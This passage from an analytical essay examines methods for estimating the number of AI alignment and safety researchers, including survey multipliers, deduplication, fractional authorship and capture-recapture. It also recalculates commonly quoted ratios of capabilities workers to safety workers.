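The number rose almost sevenfold, but part of that rise came from people relabelling work they already did. Suppose 100 of the 300 had already worked on AI governance in 2022 and described it as "technology policy". The field would then have only about doubled, from 145 people to 300. One could estimate how many of the 300 were new to the subject by checking what a sample of them published before 2022.

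A label also doesn't show how much time someone spends on a topic. A law professor can list AI governance after writing one article about it, and has no reason to remove it after moving on. Civil servants who write AI rules all day may have no profile. McAleese's non-technical total grew by a similar factor, but its definition had widened, so it can't confirm that the sevenfold rise was real growth.

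People can benefit from being listed as interested in AI safety. 80,000 Hours published *Fill out this census of everyone interested in reducing catastrophic risks from AI* and promised to share the answers with over 100 potential employers or cofounders. The census is in effect a recruitment list. It is open to anyone who wants to contribute, and a job seeker has more reason to fill it in than a researcher with a secure post. Adding up the entries would therefore overcount people who hope to join the field and undercount those already in it.

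In other places the label has little value or may even be unwelcome. A survey that asks "Do you work on AI safety?" would miss some academics who do this research but don't use the label. A question that describes the work instead might include them.

### The multiplier method

A survey can still yield a total if some of its respondents belong to a group of known size. Suppose 400 people say that they work in a field, and 120 of them belong to a professional network with 300 members, all of whom work in it. The survey has reached 120 of 300 members, or 40%. If it has also reached 40% of everyone else, the field has

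400 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000 people

This is the multiplier method. The network serves as a benchmark, and each respondent stands for 2.5 people.

The estimate assumes that members and non-members respond at the same rate. Members may well respond more often, because they are usually easier to reach and more interested. If they respond twice as often, the survey has reached only 20% of non-members. The 280 non-members who replied then represent 1,400 people, and the total with the 300 members is 1,700.

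| Members' response rate compared with others' | Share of non-members reached | Non-members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 80% | 350 | 650 |
| Equal | 40% | 700 | 1,000 |
| Twice as high | 20% | 1,400 | 1,700 |
| Four times as high | 10% | 2,800 | 3,100 |

The same 400 replies are consistent with every row, so they can't show which one is right. Errors in the inputs also distort the basic estimate. If 60 of the 300 names on the membership list belong to people who have left the field, the benchmark should be 240 and the estimate falls to 800. If instead 40 of the 280 non-members claim to work in the field but don't, the estimate falls to 900.

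Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* used this method to estimate the size of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The community overlaps with AI safety but is much broader. Rethink Priorities compared its respondents with several groups:

| Benchmark | Took the survey | Size of group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in a shared chat who answered a poll | 11 | 28 | 39% |
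| Users of the movement's forum | 613 | 1,522 | 40% |
| Regular attendees of local groups | 907 | 2,124 | 43% |
| People who had pledged to donate (2018 survey) | 843 | 4,400 | 19% |

The first three shares are similar, although a poll of 28 people could easily be off by 15 percentage points or more. The donors' share would imply about 13,000 people in the community. Rethink Priorities rejected this benchmark because many people who sign the pledge have little other involvement in the community and so are less likely to see the survey.

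The other groups have the opposite problem, since their members tend to be highly engaged. Rethink Priorities therefore applied the 40% only to its 926 highly engaged respondents, which gives 2,315 people. It had to guess what share of moderately engaged people the survey had reached. A share of 30% would put the whole community at 4,758, and 10% would put it at 9,645. The final estimate was about 6,500, with a 90% interval from 4,700 to 10,000. The interval is wide mostly because it is uncertain how often less engaged people respond.

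A survey that reaches highly engaged effective altruists more easily will probably also overstate the share of the community working on AI. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher who works on the effective altruism survey reported that highly engaged members give AI risk more priority than less engaged members do. AE Studio found lukewarm support for AI risk as a cause in a separate survey of about 250 members, but it aimed that survey at people outside technical alignment, which would have excluded some of the strongest supporters.

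A reader asked AE Studio how many alignment researchers there were and what share of them its survey had reached, but got no answer in the thread. Going by McAleese's technical totals of 277 FTE in 2022 and 604 in 2025, 125 people would be between a fifth and a half. Using that share to estimate the total would be circular, because it would only return McAleese's numbers.

An independent benchmark would have to be fairly large. In the 2021 survey, 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit. In a similar survey, which also covered many other organisations, only 1 of 43 did. With MIRI as the benchmark, the field would be 5.4 times MIRI's size based on the first survey and 43 times based on the second. One more reply from MIRI in the second survey would have roughly halved its estimate.

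Several benchmarks would be safer than one, provided they differ in how close they are to the safety community. For alignment, they might include a specialist institute, a team at an AI company and a university department whose members rarely read the forums. If 40% of the institute's alignment researchers replied but only 10% of the department's did, each reply from the institute should count as 2.5 people and each reply from a similar department as 10.

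## Double counting, missing people and overlapping lists

Staff lists, author lists and surveys each miss different people, so combining them should give a fuller count. But the same person is often on several lists, and adding the lists together counts that person several times. Matching names across the lists fixes this, and the matches can also be used to estimate how many people are on no list.

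### One person, several entries

An alignment researcher might work four days a week at an AI company and one day at a university, mentor a student on a research fellowship and post on the Alignment Forum. Adding up company staff, university staff, fellowship mentors and forum authors would count this person four times. Counting in FTE should prevent this, because nobody can be more than one FTE, but someone who estimates FTE from team pages may still count the researcher as one FTE at the company and another at the university.

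Readers found several cases of double counting in McAleese's 2022 count. One reader checked five people listed at the Leverhulme Centre and found that another Cambridge centre's total already included one of them. An early version also counted Alignment Forum users separately. A reader looked at eight people who wrote top posts that year and found that four or five were already counted under an employer, such as DeepMind. McAleese then replaced the estimate of forum users with the "Other" row, which was meant to avoid this overlap.

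Fellowships cause a similar problem because they borrow mentors from elsewhere, as a reader of *What holds AI safety together* pointed out. Its authors replied that fellows, too, might list their university as their affiliation. Of 647 current and former fellows at nine programmes, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up the participants of every programme they attended would count these 647 people at least 786 times.

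People who change jobs can also be counted twice when a count covers several years. In *What holds AI safety together*, fewer than 10% of the 1,815 authors have different affiliations on different papers, and most of these moved in mid-career. Someone who left a university for an AI company in 2021 would be in both institutions' totals for 2015 to 2025.

Some double counts are clerical errors. The first version of McAleese's 2025 list had two rows for Apart Research, with 10 and 40 FTE. A reader asked whether the rows were meant to separate the core team from hackathon volunteers, and McAleese replied that the duplication was a mistake. The corrected *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* has a single row of 30 FTE, and its technical total is 604 instead of 620. The new figure matches neither of the old rows nor their sum, so Apart's size was uncertain as well.

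### The total of 1,250

A later estimate puts the number of AI safety researchers worldwide at 1,250 in 2025. It takes McAleese's 1,100 and adds 100 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and 50 at Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the British research agency ARIA.

Both organisations were already on McAleese's 2025 list. The AI Security Institute has 50 FTE in the technical table and 25 in the non-technical one, and ARIA has 1. If the new figures are meant to cover everyone at the two organisations, they should replace these 76 FTE:

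1,100 − 76 + 150 = 1,174

If the 100 researchers at the institute are all technical, its 25 non-technical FTE should stay in the count, which gives 1,199. The total of 1,250 is right only if the institute has 100 researchers *in addition to* the 75 FTE that McAleese counted, and Safeguarded AI has 50 in addition to ARIA's one. That seems unlikely, so the total probably double-counts 51 to 76 people, or 4–6%.

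Calling all 1,250 "researchers" is a bigger problem. About 500 of them are McAleese's non-technical FTE, which include 20 at the campaign group Pause AI. The sum also mixes FTE with headcounts. Correcting the double count gives 1,174, which is still probably too low for the whole field because McAleese's list misses so many academics and company staff.

### From names to people

One person can appear in author lists under several names. If Jane Smith also publishes as "J. Smith", a program that doesn't merge the two names will count two people. A program can also count several people as one when they share a name. In one of the AI co-author networks in *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020), the most cited author is "Zhang, Y", with 475 citations. Many researchers share that surname and initial, so the citations may well belong to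 several people.

To tell authors apart, one can compare their affiliations, co-authors and subjects, or use ORCID, a system in which researchers register for a personal ID number. These methods are imperfect because people change employers and subjects, and many papers don't give an ORCID number for every author.

Papers need matching too, because the same work often appears first as a preprint and later at a conference. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints partly for this reason. Matching by title is the usual solution, but it fails when authors change the title. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which presents the results of the 2026 conference tracker, reports that 45 papers couldn't be retrieved because their titles had changed before publication.

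### How many papers make a researcher

Many authors contribute to a single safety paper and never return to the subject. Counting only people with at least two papers removes them. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, this reduces the 20,690 authors to 4,564:

| Authors whose papers matched | All authors | At least two papers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only safety keywords | 9,634 | 1,233 | 87% |
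| Only ethics keywords | 7,264 | 1,003 | 86% |
| Both | 3,792 | 2,328 | 39% |

The "both" group shrinks least because people who write more papers have more chances to match both sets of keywords. After the cut, there are 1,233 safety authors if only those who matched safety keywords alone are counted, and 3,561 if the "both" group is included. Including or excluding that group therefore changes the count almost as much as the threshold does.

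A threshold also makes mistakes with names more serious. Suppose an author needs two papers to be counted. If Jane Smith has two papers under different versions of her name, each version has only one paper, and she is left out. Two people with the same name and one paper each look like a single author with two papers, who is counted. An author with only one paper can also be counted if its preprint and conference version are treated as separate papers.

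A ratio of safety authors to AI authors needs the same publication threshold for both groups. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) kept only the 18,897 AI authors with more than five preprints, to exclude marginal contributors. Comparing them with safety authors who have two or more papers would make the safety field look too large relative to AI, because the stricter rule removes more people from the AI side.

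The same study shows how much double counting can result from adding up subfields. It divided AI into nine subfields, and only 12.55% of authors worked in just one. Authors worked in at least 2.4 on average, so adding the nine author counts together would give a total of more than 46,000 for only 18,897 people.

### Sharing out the credit

When people from several institutions write a paper together, *full counting* gives each institution credit for a whole paper. *Fractional counting* divides the credit among them. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used fractional counting to compare five AI companies with six American universities. They covered research on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and proceeded in four steps:

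1. They removed duplicate versions of the same paper, generally keeping the peer-reviewed one.
2. They assigned each author to one institution. If an author listed several, they chose one of the eleven they were studying, or otherwise the first on the list.
3. They gave each institution its share of the paper's authors. If two of four authors were from OpenAI, OpenAI received half a paper.
4. They added up the shares.

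| Safety and reliability papers | Full counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 795 | 438 |
| Companies | 383 | 255 |
| **Total** | **1,178** | **693** |

Most of the difference of 485 is presumably credit that belongs to co-authors at other institutions, but some of it could be double counting. A paper with co-authors at Stanford and Google DeepMind belongs in both rows, and if Strauss and colleagues counted it in both, they had fewer than 1,178 distinct papers. They found little co-authorship between the two groups, so any double counting is probably small.

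Fractional counting reduced the number of safety papers by 41% but hardly changed safety's share of all the papers, which went from 12.5% to 13.6%. The share barely moved because other generative AI papers also had outside co-authors, so their count fell by a similar amount. The counting method therefore affects a total much more than a share.

The second step prevents an author from counting twice, but it favours the eleven institutions. Someone who works at Berkeley and at a small alignment nonprofit counts only for Berkeley. A different rule can change the ranking. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* assigns each paper to the organisation that seems to have led it, and treats a fellowship as the host even if only the acknowledgements mention the fellowship. By this rule, MATS comes first with 48 papers and Google DeepMind has 42. Counting every paper with a Google DeepMind author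 raises the company's total to 107.

None of these methods counts people. An author who spends a year on a paper with 19 others earns a twentieth of a paper, while someone who writes a short paper alone earns a whole one. To estimate working time, it is better to divide each *person* among fields, according to the share of their papers that are about safety. Here are three invented authors:

| Author | Safety papers | All papers | Any safety paper | Two or more | Fractional |
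|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established safety specialist | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Occasional contributor | 2 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| New safety specialist | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **3** | **2** | **2.1** |

The threshold and the fractional count give almost the same total, but the threshold includes an occasional contributor and excludes a full-time specialist. Fractional counting is better in a fast-growing field with many newcomers, though it still assumes that every paper takes equal work and leaves out unpublished research.

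### Estimating how many people are on no list

Merging duplicates gives the number of distinct people on at least one list, but leaves out anyone who is on none of them. Biologists face a similar problem when they can't catch every animal in a lake or forest. They catch some, tag them and let them go, then catch a second group and use the share that already have tags to estimate the total. This method is called capture–recapture, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software and the number of academic articles on a topic.

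For people, each list serves as a catch. Let N be the unknown size of the field, n1 and n2 the number of people on the two lists, and m the number on both. If the second list is a fair sample of the field, the share of its members who are also on the first list should be close to the share of the whole field on the first list:

m ÷ n2 ≈ n1 ÷ N

Rearranging gives

N ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ m

Suppose one list has 600 names, another has 500, and 200 names are on both. Together they contain 600 + 500 − 200 = 900 people. The estimate for the whole field is

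600 × 500 ÷ 200 = 1,500

so 600 people are on neither list. The multiplier method for surveys is the same calculation, with the respondents as one list and the benchmark group as the other.

The simple formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when there is no overlap. Statisticians often use a corrected version, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1, which gives 1,497 in this example. Allowing only for chance, the true number could be between about 1,370 and 1,630, but that range is valid only if the method's assumptions hold.

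*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture–recapture to deaths in Gaza, states four assumptions: nobody enters or leaves the population between the two lists, everyone is equally likely to be on a given list, being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, and there are no mistakes in matching people.

Alignment research would violate the first assumption unless the lists were from nearly the same date. Suppose a field has 1,000 people when someone compiles the first list. By the time of the second, 200 have left and 500 have joined, so the field has 1,300. The method would give about 1,625, more than the field had on either date.

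Matching errors also tend to make the estimate too high. If 20 of the 200 shared people appear under different names on the two lists, the overlap seems to be 180 and the estimate rises from 1,500 to 1,667. Including people who don't belong to the field can also raise the estimate. If 100 of the 500 people on the second list don't work on alignment, and none of them is on the first, the correct estimate is 600 × 400 ÷ 200 = 1,200. The estimate of 1,500 is too high by a factor of 1.25, which is 1 divided by the second list's precision of 80%. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) derives the same rule for the case where the other list is complete and correct.

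### Lists from the same community

The most serious problem in counting the people who work on alignment is that some are much easier to find than others. A well-known researcher at a safety institute is likely to be on a staff list, a forum and a list of mentors, while a professor who works on the same problems but doesn't call them alignment may be on none of them. The lists then overlap a lot because the same prominent people are on many of them, which makes the field look smaller than it is.

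Suppose a field has 400 people inside the AI safety community and 1,600 outside it. Each of two lists includes half of the insiders and a tenth of the outsiders, independently of the other list.

| | True number | On each list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 400 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Outsiders | 1,600 | 160 | 16 | 1,600 |
| **Both groups together** | **2,000** | **360** | **116** | **1,117** |

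The method gives exactly the right number for each group separately but misses almost half the field when applied to both together. The solution is to estimate each group separately and add the results, provided the lists record something that distinguishes insiders from outsiders, such as their employer. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops a more general version that can use many such characteristics at once.

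No calculation can count people who had no chance of being on either list. If both lists came from safety organisations, the estimate would cover only the kind of people those organisations know. But most recent safety papers at leading conferences have no known link to such organisations.

Lists can also depend on each other because one was used to make the other. McAleese thanks Ryan Kidd of MATS for sharing data on safety organisations. McAleese's list and one from MATS would therefore probably overlap a lot, but that would be weak evidence that the two lists included nearly everyone.

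Some pairs of lists have the opposite problem of overlapping too little. Few people appear on the staff lists of both an AI company and a university, because most people have only one main employer. Applying the formula to these lists would give an estimate that is far too high, even if both lists were complete. A staff list should therefore be compared with a different kind of list, such as a list of people who recently published papers.

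### Adding a third list

Two lists give only three numbers: the people on the first alone, on the second alone and on both. Those are enough to estimate the total but not to test whether the lists are independent. A third list divides people into seven groups, one for each combination of lists. More importantly, it includes some of the people the first two lists missed.

Return to the lists of 600 and 500 people, and add a third with 220:

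| | On both of the first two lists | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the third list | 50 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Not on the third list | 150 | 350 | 260 | Unknown |

Among people on the third list who are also on the first, 50 are on the second and 50 are not, so the odds of being on the second are 1 to 1. Among people on the third list who are not on the first, 40 are on the second and 80 are not, so the odds are 1 to 2. Being on the first list therefore doubles the odds of being on the second, and the two lists are not independent.

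Now assume the same is true of people who are not on the third list. Of those on the first list, 150 are on the second and 350 are not, which is 3 to 7. For those not on the first list, the odds should be half as high, or 3 to 14. Since 260 of them are on the second list, the number on no list is

260 × 14 ÷ 3 ≈ 1,213

The three lists contain 980 people between them, so the estimate for the whole field is about 2,190 instead of 1,500. Statisticians usually make such estimates with log-linear models, which the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* describes as very useful. With these models, they can include more lists and compare different assumptions about which lists depend on each other.

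The third list helps only if it reaches people the others miss. One from the same community would find few outsiders, so the estimate would still be too low. The data also cannot show whether the first two lists are related in the same way among people who are not on the third list as among people who are on it.

### Uses so far

Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate of the number of alignment researchers. Published research on science has used the method mostly to count documents. *About the size of Google Scholar* (2014) used the overlap between Google Scholar and a Microsoft index to estimate how many documents Google Scholar contained, and *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) used overlapping bibliographies to estimate the size of a literature.

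The closest use of overlapping lists to count a workforce seems to be Panos Ipeirotis's attempt to count the workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. *Capture-recapture model*, on machinelearning.wtf, quotes his work. *Counting Researchers* (Ayan, Haak and Ginther, 2021) estimated the number of scientists worldwide from official data on research staff and surveys of employees. Alignment has no official data of this kind, which makes overlapping lists more attractive.

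The main obstacle is that published counts rarely include names. McAleese's tables give only a number for each organisation, so they can't be matched against another list. A first attempt could compare lists of staff named on public team pages, authors with recent safety papers, and fellowship mentors. All three lists would cover the same few months and use one definition of alignment. Much of the mentor list is already public. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects projects and mentor streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. The author list would be the most valuable because many of the people on it have no connection to the safety community. The estimate would still leave out company staff who don't publish, mentor or appear on a public team page, because they would have no chance of being on any of the lists.

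## The widely quoted ratios, traced and recalculated

People who quote ratios of capabilities to alignment workers usually divide one rough total by another, often from a different source. They rarely have matched lists of names for the two groups. As others repeat the figures, they tend to change the description of who each total counts.

### Aschenbrenner's 300 to 1

The best-known ratio comes from Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay, which compared "plausibly 100,000" capabilities researchers with 300 alignment researchers. Those figures give a ratio of 333 to 1, which Aschenbrenner stated as about 300 to 1.

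Aschenbrenner took the 300 from a recent post and found it plausible "if we're counting generously". It matches McAleese's rounded total for technical safety in 2022. The 100,000 was a guess. Aschenbrenner supported it only with ICML's 2021 attendance of 30,000 and did not explain how to get from one conference to the whole field. Many researchers skip any given conference, and some attendees are students or recruiters.

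The guess was already circulating in 2022, when Todd put capabilities researchers at more than 100,000 and safety researchers at about 100, or ten groups of ten, in a Twitter thread that McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* mentions. That is a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The later ratio is about a third as large because it uses the same capabilities figure with a safety figure that had tripled when McAleese made a longer list. The difference between the ratios is not evidence that the gap shrank by two thirds within a year or so.

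The labels also change within the essay. Its summary compares "alignment researchers" with "capabilities researchers", but the passage that derives the ratio compares technical AI *safety* researchers with everyone who researches machine learning or AI. The larger group includes the 300 safety researchers and people who use machine learning to read medical scans. A commenter on the essay then described the 100,000 as "AI researchers, devs, and entrepreneurs".

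Something similar may have happened to the 300. Benaich and Hogarth (2022), in *State of AI Report 2022*, reported an estimated 300 safety researchers "at large AI labs". McAleese's 300 also covers universities, nonprofits and independent researchers. If Benaich and Hogarth used McAleese's total, they mislabeled it. If they had their own count, it was more than three times the 90 FTE that McAleese found at four of the largest companies in 2025.

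### "One in three hundred" and the Tencent report

A 2026 policy note, originally written for the French administration, gives seemingly independent confirmation. It estimates that there is at most one AI safety researcher for every 300 AI researchers and engineers worldwide. The same note put the number of safety researchers at 1,250.

For the number of AI researchers and engineers, the note cites a 2018 Bloomberg article, which survives as IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018). The article attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 people to the Chinese internet company Tencent. Dividing that range by 1,250 gives 160 to 240, not 300. A ratio of 300 would require 375,000 researchers and engineers. The note may allow for growth since 2017, but it shows no calculation. It also warns that the source is old, its link to Tencent's report is dead,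 and the gap has probably shrunk a good deal.

A copy of the report still exists. Tencent Research Institute's *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* (2017), a Chinese-language white paper on AI talent, puts the world total at about 300,000, with 200,000 in industry and 100,000 in universities. South China Morning Post's *China’s AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent* reported the total correctly. Bloomberg's "200,000 to 300,000" looks like a misreading that took the industry figure and the total as the ends of a range.

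The university figure covers 367 institutions. It includes about 6,000 academics and more than 70,000 master's and doctoral students, so nearly a quarter of the world's AI "talent" was still studying.

The chapters on the global workforce don't show how the 200,000 in industry was calculated, but their figures for start-ups suggest a method. They give 78,700 employees for 1,078 American AI start-ups and 39,200 for 592 Chinese ones. Tencent Research Institute then divides the American AI workforce among three layers of the industry, and the three groups add up to exactly 78,700. It therefore counts every employee as an AI practitioner, including non-technical staff such as accountants.

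The white paper counts 2,617 AI start-ups worldwide. If the 947 outside the United States and China were the same size on average as the American and Chinese ones, the start-ups would have had about 185,000 employees in total. The research teams it lists at large technology companies would add nearly 5,000. The sum is close to the industry figure of 200,000, so that figure may mostly count everyone who worked at an AI start-up. The researchers spent about two months on the white paper, filled some gaps in their data with averages and asked readers to treat the results with care.

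CSET also quotes the 300,000, but as an example of how widely estimates vary when nobody agrees on who is an AI expert. The Bloomberg article makes the same point. It sets Tencent's range beside several estimates from Element AI, a Canadian company, and each would give the policy note a different ratio:

| Who counts | People | Ratio to 1,250 safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who publish and present at the cutting edge | About 5,000 | 4 to 1 |
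| People active at AI conferences in the previous seven years | Fewer than 10,000 | Under 8 to 1 |
| LinkedIn users with a PhD since 2015, AI terms in their profile and coding skills | About 22,000 | 18 to 1 |
| The same, with a PhD from any year | At most 90,000 | 72 to 1 |
| Tencent's researchers, practitioners and students | 300,000 | 240 to 1 |

Neither company was neutral. IndustryWeek points out that Element AI's services look more attractive if customers believe they can't hire experts themselves. Tencent wrote its report with BOSS Zhipin, a recruitment site.

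All five ratios also compare a 2025 safety count with estimates from 2017 or early 2018. Todd's thread put the safety field at about 30 researchers in 2017, which would make the ratio for that year 10,000 to 1. The policy note and Aschenbrenner's essay give similar ratios only because both of the note's totals are about three or four times as large as Aschenbrenner's.

### Shares of publications

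The often quoted "2%" is ETO's estimate of the share of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022 that were about safety. Semafor first reported it, in an article that also gives 5% for American authors and 1% for China, so a quoted share is ambiguous unless the speaker says whether it covers one country or the world. People also quote "1 to 3%", which fits ETO's successive worldwide estimates of 2% and about 3%, and Toner and Acharya's rougher "less than 1%".

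These percentages go out of date quickly. The policy note takes 3.3% for 2023 from ETO's dashboard and adds a preliminary 7.5% for 2025, which its writers call highly uncertain. To turn a share into a ratio, divide the other papers by the safety papers:

- 2% is 49 to 1
- 3.3% is 29 to 1
- 7.5% is 12 to 1

Reading "2% of papers" as "one researcher in 50" also assumes that safety researchers publish as often as everyone else. At companies, they probably publish more than their colleagues. Semafor noted that large technology companies began keeping most of their breakthroughs to themselves after ChatGPT appeared.

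### 30 to 1 and 2,000 to 1

The 30 to 1 figure comes from *The AI Dilemma*, a talk by Harris and Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns about the harms of technology. They described a "30 to 1 gap" between people who build AI or do "gain of function research" on it and people who work on safety, but gave no source. ("Gain of function" is a virology term for making a pathogen more capable.) The Center's page for the podcast version, also titled *The AI Dilemma* (2023), has no source either, only a mention that safety researchers are "in short supply".

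If Harris and Raskin had in mind the 300 safety researchers that others were quoting at the time, their ratio implies about 9,000 people building AI. That is a reasonable guess for the staff of a few large companies, but not for the whole field. The ratio is a tenth of Aschenbrenner's from the same year. Both could be roughly right if Harris and Raskin meant only the leading developers, but they gave no source, so nobody can check.

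The 2,000 to 1 ratio attributed to Stuart Russell compares funding, not headcount. According to Shortform's podcast summary *AI Expert Warns* (2026), Tristan Harris credited Russell with the estimate, which compares funding for making AI more powerful with funding for making it safe. The summary does not give the amounts, the year or the kinds of spending involved.

Anyone who repeats the figure as a ratio of people makes a very different claim. With 604 people in technical safety, it would mean 1.2 million capabilities researchers, more than twice CSET's estimate of the number of AI developers in the United States. The ratio is uncertain even for money. The policy note estimates about 500 to 1 when it compares the cost of building data centres with safety funding, and those data centres serve paying customers as well as research.

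### The same counts in a grid

More recent counts don't solve the problem, because there are still many ways to pair them. The grid below divides six estimates of the AI workforce by three totals from McAleese's 2025 list: 478 technical FTE (excluding evaluations, AI security and forecasting), all 604 technical FTE, and about 1,100 FTE including policy and other non-technical work.

| AI workforce | ÷ 478 | ÷ 604 | ÷ 1,100 | Mismatch of place or date | Mismatch of role |
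|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 staff at frontier companies | 36 | 28 | 15 | Selected companies against the whole world | Includes sales, legal and safety staff |
| 60,000 AI researchers who publish | 126 | 99 | 55 | Only China, the EU and the US | Leaves out people who don't publish |
| 100,000 in Aschenbrenner's guess | 209 | 166 | 91 | From 2023 | All of machine learning |
| 300,000 in Tencent's total | 628 | 497 | 273 | From 2017 | Includes students and probably all start-up staff |
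| 519,000 AI developers | 1,086 | 859 | 472 | United States against the whole world | Includes engineers who adapt existing models |
| 1.6 million AI professionals | 3,347 | 2,649 | 1,455 | 84 countries, with little data on China | Most don't build advanced AI |

The ratios range from 15:1 to more than 3,300:1. Besides the mismatches in the table, they all share another, because each divides a headcount, or something close to one, by full-time equivalents (FTE). If many people in the larger group work on AI only part of the time, the ratio is too high.

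The 28 to 1 in the top row divides 17,000 company staff by McAleese's 604 FTE, but only 90 of those FTE were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Most of the rest were at institutes, universities and government bodies. Dividing the 17,000 by the 90 gives about 190 to 1, which comes closer to comparing staff within the same companies, though the 17,000 also includes staff at a few others.

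Correcting the 859 to 1 ratio for geography also raises it. The 604 includes 50 FTE at the UK's AI Security Institute, 30 at Google DeepMind in London, 10 at Peking University and 10 at LawZero in Canada. Removing just these leaves 504 and a ratio of about 1,030 to 1. Correcting the mismatch in roles would lower the ratio by an unknown amount, because CSET would count an engineer at a bank who builds a chatbot, but McAleese's list would leave out a colleague who makes that chatbot more honest.

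### Ratios whose sides match

A fair ratio needs the same places, dates, roles and units on both sides. Three comparisons come close.

**Staff of four AI companies.** Olson's reported count of 373 safety staff among 11,000 employees gives about 28 other employees per safety employee. McAleese's narrower figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, plus the four FTE that xAI reported, total 89, or about 120 to 1. This second ratio is probably somewhat too high, because the safety figures are from 2025 and the companies have grown since. The range of roughly 30 to 120 to 1 therefore reflects two different definitions of safety staff. The 11,000 include everyone the companies employ, so the range describes their hiring better than their research effort.

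**Staff of OpenAI.** Kolter's figure of about 200 people working on safety, out of 4,000 to 4,500 employees, means there are about 19 to 22 other employees for each safety worker. This is the best-sourced safety count for any single company, but it defines safety broadly, so the ratio for alignment alone would be much higher. If, for illustration, 50 of the 200 were alignment researchers, there would be about 80 to 90 other employees for each one.

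**Papers at leading conferences.** Safety papers made up 6.4% of papers in 2025 according to Silva, and 8.3% in 2026 according to the conference tracker, which gives between 11 and 15 other papers for every safety paper. If alignment made up the same share of safety papers in those years as in each collection overall (26% and 30%), there were about 40 to 60 other papers for every alignment paper. Both sides of each ratio come from the same conferences and the same classifier. But the ratios are of papers, not people, and they leave out any work that companies keep secret.

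A worldwide ratio of researchers doesn't belong with these three, because the two recent estimates of how many people do AI research differ by a factor of almost nine. Hook's is 60,000 and Stanford HAI's is 523,000, even though Stanford HAI's leaves out China. Improving the safety count would barely help until someone settles who counts as an AI researcher.

### Is capabilities work growing faster?

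One reader of McAleese's 2025 analysis thought safety was falling behind and estimated that capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year. As evidence, the reader said that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size, and that the number of machine-learning papers was doubling roughly every two years. The table converts these figures into yearly rates, assuming the staff figures run to 2025, and compares them with the closest figures for safety.

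| What grew | Safety | AI more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16–35% (technical FTE on McAleese's lists, 2022–2025) | About 78% at OpenAI and over 32% at Anthropic and DeepMind (all staff, 2021–2025) |
| Papers worldwide | Over 32% (ETO, 2017–2022) | About 41% (doubling every two years) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences | About 183% (Silva, 2023–2025) | Under 41% (same conferences and years) |

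The top row supports the reader's view, but it compares safety specialists with everyone the companies employ, and much of the companies' recent hiring has been in sales.

It is unclear whether safety papers worldwide grew faster than AI papers as a whole. Semafor reported that safety papers "more than quadrupled" between 2017 and 2022. At 41% a year, all AI papers would have multiplied by 5.7 over the same five years, and "more than quadrupled" could mean more or less than that.

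Only the bottom row compares like with like, and in that row safety grew much faster. Some of that growth came from researchers who moved from image classifiers to language models, which brought their work under Silva's definition of safety. Companies may also have been publishing less of their capabilities research. These could explain part of an eightfold increase in two years, but hardly all of it, so safety research at these ten conferences has grown faster than AI research as a whole. OpenAI's total staff, however, has grown faster than the technical safety field on McAleese's lists, and the growth in the number of capabilities *researchers* is unknown.

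Two counts of OpenAI staff suggest a false trend because they cover different groups. In 2023 Aschenbrenner reported about 7 people on the company's scalable alignment team and about 400 employees, or 57 employees for each team member. Dividing 4,500 employees in 2026 by Kolter's 200 gives 22.5 employees for each person counted. Comparing the two ratios makes the share of staff working on safety appear to have more than doubled, but the 7 were a single research team, while the 200 include people who run evaluations, write model policy and carry out investigations.

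Over a few years, growth rates also affect the ratio less than definitions do. If safety work grew by 26% a year and capabilities work by 35%, a ratio of 28 to 1 would rise to about 34 to 1 after three years. Moving one column to the left in the grid changes the ratio by more than that.

The ratio can also fall while the difference in headcount grows. If the number of safety staff rose by 50% in a year from 604, and the number of company staff rose by 20% from 17,000, the ratio would drop from 28:1 to about 23:1. But the companies would have added 3,400 people and the safety field only 302.

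### What a ratio of people leaves out

Counting researchers leaves out the computing power they have, and those who train and test large models need a lot of it. Suppose a company has 280 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers, and each costs $1 million a year. It also spends $2.72 billion a year on computing for the capabilities teams and $10 million on computing for the safety team. The ratio of people is 28 to 1, but the ratio of total spending is $3 billion to $20 million, or 150 to 1. If the company gave the safety team ten times as much computing, the spending ratio would fall to about 27 to 1 without any hiring.

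This is one reason Russell's ratio could be so much higher than most ratios of people. It also affects where safety researchers can do useful work. Semafor predicted that those who needed the largest computers would have to join the companies that owned them.

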